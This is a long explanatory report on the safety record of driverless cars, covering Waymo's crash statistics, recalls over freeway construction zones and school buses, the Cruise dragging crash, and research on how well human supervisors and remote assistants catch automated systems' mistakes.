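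Jang's main result on rear-end crashes therefore uses the damage data. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers, the two counts are equal. This method doesn't need mileage data, so it can include companies that publish none, but it can't show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers do.

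A car that brakes abruptly and unnecessarily could cause others to hit it, even if the law blames the driver behind. If Waymo's cars did this often enough to outweigh their other advantages, they would be hit from behind more often than human-driven cars. Teoh and colleagues found that they were hit at a 40% lower rate, though with only 13 such crashes, the uncertainty interval just includes no difference. Waymo's larger dataset shows 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, including those where the Waymo car hit the vehicle ahead. Some of Waymo's stops may still be badly judged, but they have not made rear-end crashes more common overall.

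### How many miles it takes to judge deaths

Deaths are so rare that even 271 million miles may not be enough to compare them. Suppose a fleet truly reduces crashes by a share *r*, and *B* is the number of crashes human drivers would have over the same distance. For an 80% chance of showing with 95% confidence that the fleet is safer, a standard approximation gives

$$B \approx \left(\frac{1.64 + 0.84\sqrt{1-r}}{r}\right)^2$$

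*B* is about 6 for an 80% reduction and about 144 for a 20% reduction, because a smaller difference is harder to tell from luck. Dividing *B* by the human crash rates in the IIHS study gives the distance a company's cars need to drive.

| True reduction | Police-reportable crashes | Injury crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6 million miles | 4.3 million miles | 290 million miles |
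| 50% | 4.9 million miles | 13 million miles | 910 million miles |
| 20% | 35 million miles | 96 million miles | 6.5 billion miles |

Waymo has driven almost enough miles to show an 80% reduction in fatal crashes, if it has achieved one. Koopman told Zipper that a clear comparison would take about 2 billion miles. By this formula, that distance would be enough to show a reduction of about 35%. At its pace in the first half of 2026, Waymo would need more than eight years to reach 2 billion miles, although its fleet is growing.

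Waymo agrees that it can't yet draw statistical conclusions about deaths alone, and groups deaths with serious injuries. It has also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of them when it took the place of the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it took the place of the other driver. But this is the company's own simulation, and it can't include fatal mistakes that only software would make.

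### The fatal crashes so far

Waymo has driven more than the 250 million miles required under the 3/*N* rule for a fleet with no deaths, but its cars have been in fatal crashes. With two deaths recorded, the requirement rises to about 530 million miles.

One of the two was a seven-car crash in San Francisco. The other was in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025. According to Waymo's federal filing, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a Waymo was slowing to turn into a car park and giving way to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist hit its rear corner and fell into the next lane. Understanding AI reports that the motorcyclist landed in the path of another car and died in hospital.

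A third death followed in Dallas in August 2026, after the period Waymo's data cover. Police said a car hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). EVwire reports that the Waymo was empty.

Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, divided Waymo's first 127 million miles by its two fatal crashes. This gave one death per 64 million miles, which he told Zipper was worse than the American average of one per 80 million. He and Koopman both said Waymo had not driven enough miles to support a clear conclusion.

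The calculation also counts miles inconsistently. When two cars collide and one person dies, the national rate includes both cars' miles, while Raifman's includes only the Waymo's. Counting vehicles in fatal crashes for both Waymo and human drivers avoids this. In the areas Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers had a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, excluding freeways. At that rate, they would have had nearly three in 127 million miles, compared with Waymo's two.

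Human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Waymo may still have had only two by June 2026, and a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. Waymo's data imply about three crashes with a death or serious injury, so there could have been a third fatal crash. The chance of three or fewer is 15%. The record therefore suggests fewer deaths than with human drivers, but the difference doesn't meet the usual standard for statistical significance.

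In Tempe and Dallas, other road users initiated the crashes, and Zipper writes that Waymo was not directly responsible for either of the first two deaths. But analysts can't simply remove such crashes from Waymo's total, because the figures for human drivers also include crashes in which the driver did nothing wrong. The three deaths are also weak evidence of how often a mistake by Waymo's software might kill someone.

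A safer car can still increase the number of crashes if it leads to more driving. Koopman therefore prefers to count deaths per person instead of per mile. Waymo replies that it would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cause a net rise in crashes. A better test is what share of its miles replace human driving. Waymo has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for the human driving it replaces, so it reduces injury crashes if at least 18% of its miles, including empty ones, replace miles that people would have driven. It might not reach that share if most of its passengers would otherwise have taken the train.

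### Tesla, Zoox, Baidu and driverless trucks

Waymo's results don't extend to other companies. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and Cruise, once Waymo's main rival, closed after one of its cars dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 crashes of driverless Cruise cars that a reasonable person might have reported, but they couldn't calculate a crash rate because Cruise's mileage wasn't available.

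| Operator | Driverless miles | Crash information |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million by June 2026 | Federal reports with descriptions, and a public list |
| Tesla | Too little published for a rate | Federal reports with the descriptions removed |
| Zoox | Too little published for a rate | Federal reports with descriptions |
| Baidu's Apollo Go | More than 118 million by February 2026 | No official public data |

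Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026, but a small fleet could easily go that long without one even if it drove no better than people. At the IIHS human rate, a fleet would have to drive about 2 million miles without an injury crash to show that it was safer. Tesla also removes nearly all the important details from its reports, so outsiders can't tell what happened in its other crashes. AGI Friday's *Tesla Robotaxis vs Human Drivers (and Waymos and Zooxes)* attempted a comparison that required "a dizzying number of assumptions" for every company except Waymo.

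Zoox, which carries passengers in Las Vegas, reported five crashes with injuries between August 2025 and mid-March 2026. The reported injuries were mostly minor, such as soreness. Some of its cars had test drivers on board, so even with full mileage figures, analysts would have to separate supervised from driverless driving.

Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis have driven far enough in China for researchers to tell whether they cause fewer injuries than human drivers do, but the Chinese government doesn't release crash data. Steven Shladover of the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors also remove the public's posts about crashes. The lack of reported crashes is therefore not evidence that Apollo Go is safe.

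Driverless trucks need their own safety data because long-distance trucks do most of their driving on freeways, which Waymo's benchmark and the IIHS study both leave out, and because a loaded truck takes longer to stop than a car and hits harder. Teoh and colleagues write that companies other than Waymo publish little or no mileage data for their highly automated vehicles. At city crash rates, a truck fleet that halved police-reportable crashes would need about 5 million driverless miles to demonstrate the reduction. It would need more on freeways, where there are fewer crashes per mile.

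## How driverless cars fail in unusual situations

A driverless car can be excellent at ordinary city driving and still go wrong where cones, a police officer or a stopped school bus change the usual rules. California banned Waymo from its freeways in November 2026 as an "imminent hazard", while the company's published figures showed 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The figures are consistent with the ban because nearly all of Waymo's miles are ordinary city driving.

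A fault that appears only in unusual situations can be almost invisible in an average crash rate. If such a fault caused one injury crash every 10 million miles, Waymo's injury crash rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.77 per million miles, which would be 80% lower than the rate for human drivers instead of 82%. Over the 271 million miles Waymo's cars have driven, the fault would cause 27 more injury crashes.

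### Cones on the freeway

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's own account of its driverless cars entering freeway construction zones. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five more on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operation dealt with closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones beside their lane and into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

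The recall report attributes the failures to software that sometimes did not recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards.

A textbook planner, which compares the expected penalties of its options, illustrates the second cause. Suppose a truck ahead brakes, and the only empty lane is behind a row of cones. The planner estimates a one in 10,000 chance of hitting the truck, and a collision has a penalty of a million, so staying in lane has an expected penalty of 100. The car crosses the cones if its designers set the penalty for doing so at 50, but stays in lane if they set it at 200. At 100,000, it stays in lane unless the chance of hitting the truck is above one in ten. These numbers are invented, but any planner of this kind needs some such penalty, and no single value suits both an empty closed lane and one full of workers.

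When Waymo filed the recall with NHTSA on 17 June, it described the remedy only in general terms. By 29 June it had updated all 3,871 affected cars. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its procedures to spot planned closures in advance and let remote staff help a car that entered one. According to the recall report, the cars returned to freeways from 25 June, but Sataua reports that rides came back gradually from late July. The earlier date may refer to driving without paying passengers.

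Despite the remedy, Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. On 6 November, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it. Three more closed-lane incidents followed on 9 November.

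The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November and announced the order six days later. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman as saying that the new incidents came after the restrictions and corrections that followed 18 May. The order stands until Waymo shows the DMV that its corrections work.

Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It continues to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. On 19 November it filed a second freeway recall, covering 4,488 cars, apparently its whole fleet. As of 30 November it had no final fix, so the remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

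### Rules that come from people

Cones are hard for a robotaxi partly because they contradict its stored map, which shows an open lane. The company can add planned closures to the map, but road crews start early, finish late and move cones during the night. The traffic break on Interstate 280 had no cones or signs. Police signalled other drivers to stay behind by the way they drove, and those drivers understood.

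Hand signals raise a similar problem. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes another recall, which Waymo filed on 19 November after a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A human driver knows that an order to stop still applies when a bus passes in front of the person who gave it, but software must be programmed to store the order and detect when it ends. Waymo had completed an update to address this on 6 November.

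A driverless car can recognize a hazard and still fail to respond correctly. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo disclosed that on higher-speed roads its cars might detect a lane too flooded to cross and slow down, but not stop. While engineers worked on the software, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, according to NHTSA. Restricting where and when the cars can drive (their operational design domain) is quick and doesn't require retraining a network, but someone has to know in advance which roads will flood.

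A lack of training data may explain some of these failures, but not all of them. A situation that arises once in 10 million miles would have appeared only about 27 times in Waymo's whole driverless record, each time with different light, traffic and road layout. Simulation can multiply those examples, but only for situations the developers have thought of. Freeway construction is common, though it was relatively new to Waymo's passenger service, which began freeway trips in California in November 2025. School buses are even more common, and rarity does not explain the failures involving them.

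### A polite car and a school bus

In most of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars usually stopped, but in autumn 2025 some set off again too early.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces driverless cars' errors around school buses to a software release from August 2025. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how they predicted what other road users intended to do. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on. The feature had not caused this behaviour before. The fault appeared when the feature and the new predictions worked together, so engineers who tested only the predictions might have seen an improvement.

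Waymo found the first known case through its monitoring on 22 September 2025. Federal investigators opened an inquiry on 17 October, prompted by media reports, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025). Waymo updated its cars between 5 and 17 November, then recalled 3,067 of them in December. By then it knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions related to the fault.

The violations continued. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo with nobody on board stopped correctly for a school bus in Austin, then sent remote staff a question about whether it was a school bus with active signals. A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The same violation had a different immediate cause this time, so even a perfect repair of the August fault would not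 have prevented it.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new query into 2,895 cars because most of the incidents it had counted happened after Waymo finished the update. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that Austin's school district documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a pupil was crossing.

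Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). A later change may have worked where the first did not, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a citation depends on someone recording the violation and pursuing it. NHTSA's public summary marks the total number of incidents as confidential, so outsiders can't calculate a trend.

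People break this rule too. In the January incident, six vehicles passed the bus, and the Waymo was the only one that investigators identified as automated. Four of the others had already passed when it moved. The main difference is how the mistake spreads. Each of the other five drivers chose to pass the bus, while the August update introduced the same fault into thousands of cars within weeks.

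### When every car needs help at once

A common-cause failure occurs when one fault or event makes many units fail together. The freeway incidents seem to fit this pattern, with five cars in one night in Phoenix and seven in one day around San Francisco. If ten cars met the same gap in the cones and each had an independent one-in-ten chance of driving through it, seven or more would do so about once in 110,000 nights. If the cars share the same software and view, seven is unsurprising once the first has gone through. A road crew that sees one robotaxi enter the closure should therefore expect another, whereas it can treat one human driver's error as an isolated mistake.

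A power cut can also make many driverless cars fail at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation in San Francisco cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars stopped at affected junctions with their hazard lights on, some of them blocking traffic, and the company suspended its service that evening.

Waymo said afterwards that its cars were designed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and had passed through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed. The company had introduced these checks when its fleet was smaller.

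A surge in requests for help from cars can suddenly overwhelm the staff who answer them and jam the streets, even when every part of the system works as designed. Ten workers who each need 30 seconds per request can answer 20 a minute. On a normal evening, 300 cars that each send one request an hour produce only five a minute. If all 300 send a request within the same five minutes, the staff answer 100 in that time, and the last car waits another ten minutes in the junction.

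The remedy was to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. This reduces the backlog, but it also removes a check at junctions where a wrong decision could cause a serious crash.

Stopping is the usual safe response for a single car that is unsure what to do, but dozens of cars that stop together can trap each other and an ambulance behind them. Before expanding, a company therefore has to test how its whole fleet, as well as a single car, responds when a city loses power or phone coverage. One advantage of a shared system is that Waymo could decide to take all its cars off freeways, which no authority can do with careless human drivers.

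### The crash that Cruise did not fully describe

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a woman and fled. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but ran her over and came to a halt. The robotaxi should have stayed stopped, but its software misread the collision as a blow to the side of the car. The software was supposed to clear the lane after such a crash, so the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet (six metres) at up to about 7 mph.

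Most drivers who had just run someone over would realise, even in a panic, that the person could be under the car. The software only classified the collision and carried out the manoeuvre assigned to that category. That manoeuvre, clearing the lane, is sensible after a scraped door but not when someone may be under the car. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay still after a crash like this one.

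Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that employees played regulators a video of the crash without pointing out the dragging, and that poor internet connections sometimes interrupted the video. The company's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. It also lost its permits to deploy robotaxis and to test them without a driver, according to a paper from the California State Assembly.

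Concealing an unusual failure matters more than concealing a common one. Leaving one rear-end crash out of a list of 88 would barely change a company's crash rate. But when a company leaves the dragging out of its account of the only crash of that kind, it hides the fault, and other developers can't check whether their own cars would do the same.

### Does a harmless breach predict a serious crash?

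Waymo's reply to California was that the freeway incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, as quoted in ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). That is reassuring about what happened, but it is weak evidence about the danger, because there were so few incidents. If *p* is the chance that an entry into a closed lane ends in a collision, eleven entries in a row end without one with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>11</sup>. Setting this at 5% gives

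$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/11} \approx 0.24$$

Even if nearly one in four entries into a closure led to a collision, eleven entries in a row without one would not be extraordinary. The true risk is probably much lower, but these eleven entries alone can't show that. They also provide less evidence than eleven independent entries would, because several cars entered the same closure on the same day.

Whether breaking a rule leads to a serious crash depends on what else protects people. Waymo told NHTSA that its cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing school buses, which is a reasonable argument at low speed. With half a second to react and firm braking, a car at 25 mph stops within about 16 metres. At 65 mph it needs about 85 metres, and a worker can step out from behind a parked truck much closer than that. Breaking the same rule is therefore more alarming on a freeway, because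 braking offers less protection.

A harmless breach is also a better predictor of harm when the same fault could cause both. Washington's metro had two near-collisions in 2005, and the test its engineers devised afterwards would have revealed the fault behind the fatal crash of 2009. A robotaxi that waits too long at a dark junction is being too cautious, which is weak evidence of whether it would hit a pedestrian. Regulators should therefore ask what caused a breach before they count it as a warning. Driving at speed into a lane where people are working should count as one, whether or not anyone was in the car's path that night.

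### Does a low crash rate excuse it?

Waymo's crash record is not enough to judge California's complaint, because the comparisons with human drivers leave out freeways. Nobody has published figures showing whether robotaxis are also much safer than people on freeways. If they are, the ban may cause some crashes, since some passengers will drive themselves instead.

Even on city streets, a low average risk is a good reason not to ban driverless cars altogether, but it doesn't justify leaving a known fault in place when the company can correct it or avoid the situation. Koopman's objection to averages also applies here, because the danger from these failures falls on road workers and children leaving school buses.

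California's order fits this reasoning fairly well, because it covers freeways and leaves the rest of the service running. Bryan Reimer, the MIT researcher, wants more than a favorable comparison with human drivers. He told Sataua that nobody should expect the cars to work perfectly, but that to expand they have "gotta be magnitudes safer". That is a sensible goal, but requiring it for every new city could keep out cars that would already prevent many injuries.

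A separate pass mark for each kind of situation would be more useful than a higher average. Waymo could publish how many freeway closures its cars met and how many they entered. By the 3/*N* rule, if the cars met about 3,000 closures in varied conditions and entered none, that would indicate that they enter fewer than one in 1,000. The company could collect some of this evidence with specialists behind the wheel, if it counted a failure at every closure where they had to take over. It would also have to repeat at least some of the test after a major update, because an earlier update caused its cars to drive away from school buses.

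## Can a human supervisor catch the machine's mistakes?

A person who supervises a machine can prevent an accident, fail to prevent one, or cause one. In Austin in January 2026, a Waymo stopped correctly for a school bus, then drove past it after a remote worker gave the car a wrong answer. Adding a person makes a system safer only if that person corrects more mistakes than they introduce. Whether they do depends largely on the job the designers leave them.

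### When checking helps and when it hurts

Suppose dispatching software makes 100 recommendations, five of them wrong. A dispatcher rejects three of the wrong ones, preventing ten minutes of delay each time, but also rejects ten of the 95 good ones, adding three minutes each time. The 30 minutes prevented equal the 30 minutes added, so checking doesn't reduce the total delay. If the dispatcher catches only two of the wrong ones, the total delay is ten minutes longer than if nobody had checked.

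In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to improve results when people were better than the AI, and to worsen results when the AI was better. Most of these experiments measured performance on short tasks outside control rooms, so they are better evidence about routine advice than about rare disasters.

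Safety checks are different because one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Stopping a train for no reason delays its passengers by a few minutes, while failing to stop it may kill people. A supervisor who can only stop the machine can therefore do little harm, but one who can tell a stopped machine to go, like the worker in Austin, can remove a protection that was working.

### Bainbridge's ironies

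Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why having someone watch a machine is not enough. She was writing about industrial control rooms and aircraft. She argued that designers automate tasks because they consider people unreliable, but that designers make mistakes too, and those mistakes become part of the machine. Designers also automate only what they know how to automate, so the operator is left with the hardest tasks and seldom gets to practise them.

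Skills fade without practice. A dispatcher who resolves 40 conflicts per shift and works 200 shifts a year gets 8,000 chances to practise. If software takes over 95% of the conflicts, 400 remain. Bainbridge pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated system can rely on skills from their years of manual work, but their successors can't. Supervision may therefore work well for a decade and then get worse, even if nobody changes the software.

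A person taking over also needs an up-to-date picture of the situation. Bainbridge described plant operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A dispatcher who has to take over suddenly has no such time to prepare and must first work out which trains are waiting for which.

Even watching the software is difficult. If a railway installs it because it can compare more plans than a dispatcher can, the dispatcher can judge whether a plan looks reasonable but not whether it is the best one. In the ADA-PMB junction example, the better order of trains looked wrong to anyone who overlooked the third train.

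Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or else practise in a simulator. But trainers can only simulate faults someone has thought of. Her final irony was that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

Her paper is an argument rather than an experiment, and it predates machine learning, a technology that adds another difficulty. The International Railway Safety Council's *Optimising human AI performance by integrating human factors* (2026) contrasts conventional automation, which changes only when people retune it, with AI systems whose behaviour can change after they enter service. A supervisor who has learned the weaknesses of one version may look for the wrong mistakes in the next.

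### Automation bias and loss of attention

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it, in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students monitored instruments in a simple flight simulation, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without it. When the aid made a recommendation that the instruments contradicted, about 65% of the students followed it.

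Professional dispatchers have more training than these students and more to lose from a mistake, but they also have more reason to trust their software. If the software is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations and a dispatcher sees 40 per shift, a wrong one appears about every 25 shifts. A dispatcher who approved every recommendation without reading it would be right 99.9% of the time, and colleagues might mistake this for good judgement.

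Attention also declines when little happens. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

*Workload Dynamics in Safety-Critical Monitoring Roles* (2025) presents a model, calibrated with data from Belgian railway traffic controllers, in which stress from too much work and boredom from too little both raise the risk of error. A tool that reduces workload can therefore make supervision better or worse, depending on how busy the staff were before.

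### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. In its 2019 report, the NTSB used the car's data to reconstruct the last few seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
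| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification changes repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" |
| 1.2 | The software recognises that a collision is imminent, but delays its response by one second |
| 0.2 | The car sounds an alert and begins to slow |
| 0.02 | The operator takes hold of the steering wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of Herzberg's earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake hard. The delay gave the software time to verify the danger and the operator time to take over.

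The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and had spent about a third of the trip looking down. She looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. At about 43 mph (69 km/h), a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 55 metres. The car was about twice that distance from Herzberg when it first detected her.

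The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber. The company had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. It had a camera pointed at the operator but rarely checked the recordings. It had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted automatic braking while its own system was driving. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash with that braking switched on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

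Uber's design depended on one person staying alert, alone and at night, in a car where they seldom had to intervene. Someone who watches television at the wheel is not a typical supervisor, and a more responsible operator might have saved Herzberg's life. But a simple automatic brake would have been a better backup, because it doesn't depend on a person's attention.

### Twenty-six operators in Utrecht

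Railway experiments on how automation affects control room staff mostly measure workload. The Dutch simulator study mentioned earlier, the larger of two recent ones, had 26 operators, according to the full report from Europe's Rail. A Europe's Rail poster gives the number as 28, which would fill seven teams of four, but two operators fell ill and a simulation expert filled in.

Each team had a train driver, two traffic controllers (who set routes and deal with incidents) and a network controller (who reroutes, replans and cancels trains). In the morning, they ran ordinary trains on the line between Hoofddorp and Weesp, which passes Schiphol Airport, in two scenarios. In one, three trains ran six to ten minutes late. In the other, a police operation kept a train at Schiphol and a set of points failed. After lunch, the teams repeated both scenarios with trains that drove themselves under a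 driver's supervision. Staff rated their workload from 1 to 7.

| Average workload | Ordinary trains | Automatic driving |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic controllers, delays | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Network controllers, delays | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Traffic controllers, disruption | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Network controllers, disruption | 3.5 | 4.0 |

The increase in the delay scenario was statistically significant, but the smaller increase in the disruption scenario was not. Average trust in automation fell from 3.5 to 3.2 on a five-point scale over the day.

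The extra work arose partly because self-driving trains follow the planned times. Dutch traffic controllers normally deal with a small delay by changing when a route is set, without altering those times. With a self-driving train, a network controller has to change the plan instead. The traffic management system in the test also could not detect or resolve conflicts, so staff had to do this by hand. Automating the driving therefore gave people more planning to do, much as Bainbridge would have predicted.

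The true increase may be larger than the study measured, because all groups found the afternoon scenarios easier the second time. It may also be smaller, because the equipment was new to the controllers and had bugs. Several participants didn't rate every session, and technical problems prevented the team from analysing how well the trains ran. Even so, the controllers agreed they would not accept the system in its present form.

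Some of the drivers wanted the display to show when the software planned to start braking. Without that information, a driver who is responsible for the train can't tell whether the software is about to brake late or not at all.

### Four dispatchers in Sweden

In the Swedish study, four dispatchers tested a tool for managing orders during infrastructure problems. Each worked through two simulated two-hour scenarios, one with the tool and one without. They reported less workload with the tool, found it very easy to use and performed better. The heart-rate monitor gave unrealistic readings, so the physical measurements couldn't confirm their ratings.

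The two studies differ mainly in that the Swedish tool took over part of a dispatcher's existing work, while the Dutch system gave controllers new work and no software to help with it. The results are therefore compatible, and neither shows that automation in general raises or lowers workload.

Four people can show very little. Suppose the tool had no effect, so that each dispatcher was equally likely to report more or less work with it. All four would report less with probability

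$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = \tfrac{1}{16} \approx 6\%$$

So even a unanimous result would miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The scenarios also included large and small disruptions. If some dispatchers happened to use the tool during the smaller disruption, their workload would have been lower anyway.

Neither study measured whether people catch the machine's mistakes. Researchers could test this by hiding wrong recommendations among hundreds of good ones and counting how many of the wrong ones dispatchers reject. They would also need to count how many good ones dispatchers reject. If ten dispatchers each saw five wrong recommendations and together rejected 40 of the 50, the true detection rate would probably be between about 67% and 89%.

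### Software that argues with the dispatcher

AI4REALNET, a European research project with a budget of about €4 million, is looking for better ways to divide the work between people and AI in railways, power grids and air traffic. It runs until March 2027. Its coordinator, Bessa (2026), writes in *AINETUS* that the project starts from the view that people remain accountable while control rooms grow more demanding and more fragmented across screens.

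Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions, a tool in a power grid control room that presents evidence for and against several options instead of simply asking operators to accept or reject an answer. It is meant to make operators use their own judgement rather than follow the software blindly or ignore it.

Zinsli, Hamouche and Wäfler, in *Up-skilling human expertise with AI*, reached a similar conclusion from five two-hour interviews about a dispatching scenario. Experts try to understand a situation before looking for a solution, so the researchers want AI to help with the understanding. They suggest showing novices relevant procedures and past cases, and giving experts counterarguments to their decisions. Five interviews can't show that counterarguments improve decisions, although they can reveal how dispatchers think.

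Such tools also take time to use. If a dispatcher needs 30 seconds to approve a single recommendation and two minutes to compare three options, comparing options allows a quarter as many decisions in the same time. It suits a closure that will last all afternoon better than a dozen small conflicts in ten minutes.

The project is also developing software that predicts when an AI system is about to fail. Its warnings could help a supervisor focus on the decisions most likely to be wrong, but people may then check even less when no warning appears.

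So far the project has produced more methods than results. *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the official CORDIS summary of its work up to September 2025, lists 62 performance indicators, 12 test scenarios, and procedures for measuring workload and trust, but reports no measurements from operators. *Governed negotiation for human-centric disruption-aware railway dispatching in flatland*, from researchers connected with the project, describes a fixed-rule method that lets dispatchers see the reasons for each decision and adjust the software within limits. Nobody has yet tested this method with users.

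### Remote assistance

Robotaxi companies no longer have a person constantly supervise each car. When Waymo's software cannot determine something, such as whether a road is closed, the car sends a question to a remote assistant. The assistant looks at the camera images and answers, or suggests a path around an obstacle. The car still does the driving and can reject the suggestion.

One assistant can serve many cars. Cruise told CNBC in November 2023 that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars and answered more than 98% of requests within three seconds. Waymo told US Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of around 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

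A remote assistant's three-second response is fast for a stationary car that needs guidance but too slow to help in an emergency, since a car at 50 km/h covers 42 metres in that time. Remote assistants also can't catch a mistake that the software hasn't detected. A car that classifies a closed lane as open, for example, won't request help. Errors that the software makes with high confidence may be the most dangerous, and remote assistance helps only when the software detects its own uncertainty.

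A company can have far fewer assistants than cars only if the cars need help at different times, and during San Francisco's power cut many needed it at once. Hiring more assistants would help, but it is expensive. If 50 assistants are enough for 1,000 cars on a normal day, but a power cut makes 100 cars need help at once, the company would have to double the number of assistants for an event that happens perhaps once a year.

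In *Situation Awareness in Remote Train Operation*, Schackmann, Dreßler and colleagues (2026) expect that people will still have to handle unforeseen events on driverless trains remotely. They study how a second task affects a remote operator's grasp of the situation, and whether an alert can direct the operator's attention to what matters. This is important for staffing, because a railway saves little if each operator watches one train and does nothing else.

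### Six minutes and two seconds

Supervisors can correct a machine only if they have enough time to judge, information about what is wrong, the authority to overrule it, the skill to do better and a workable alternative. Google's traffic-light project in Boston meets all these conditions. Engineers have weeks to watch the effect of a new timing, they know the streets, and they can restore the old timing, as they did at about a third of locations.

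For faster decisions, the time available has to be worked out. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, describe a measure from power grids called the last time to decide:

$$t_{\text{last}} = t_{\text{deadline}} - t_{\text{lead}}$$

where the lead time is how long it takes to carry out the decision. Suppose two trains will reach a junction at about 10:20 and the signaller must set the first route by 10:17. If the telephone call and the route request take two minutes, the dispatcher must decide by 10:15. A recommendation that appears at 10:09 leaves six minutes, which is plenty for one decision but not for many at once.

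Suppose a pedestrian steps out 28 metres in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h, which will reach them in two seconds. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared hits the pedestrian at about 38 km/h. A person supervising an automated car does worse, because they expect the car to brake and must first notice that it hasn't. If the car would normally brake 20 metres from the pedestrian, the supervisor only starts to react at that point. The car travels another 21 metres during the 1.5-second reaction, so it hits the pedestrian at full speed.

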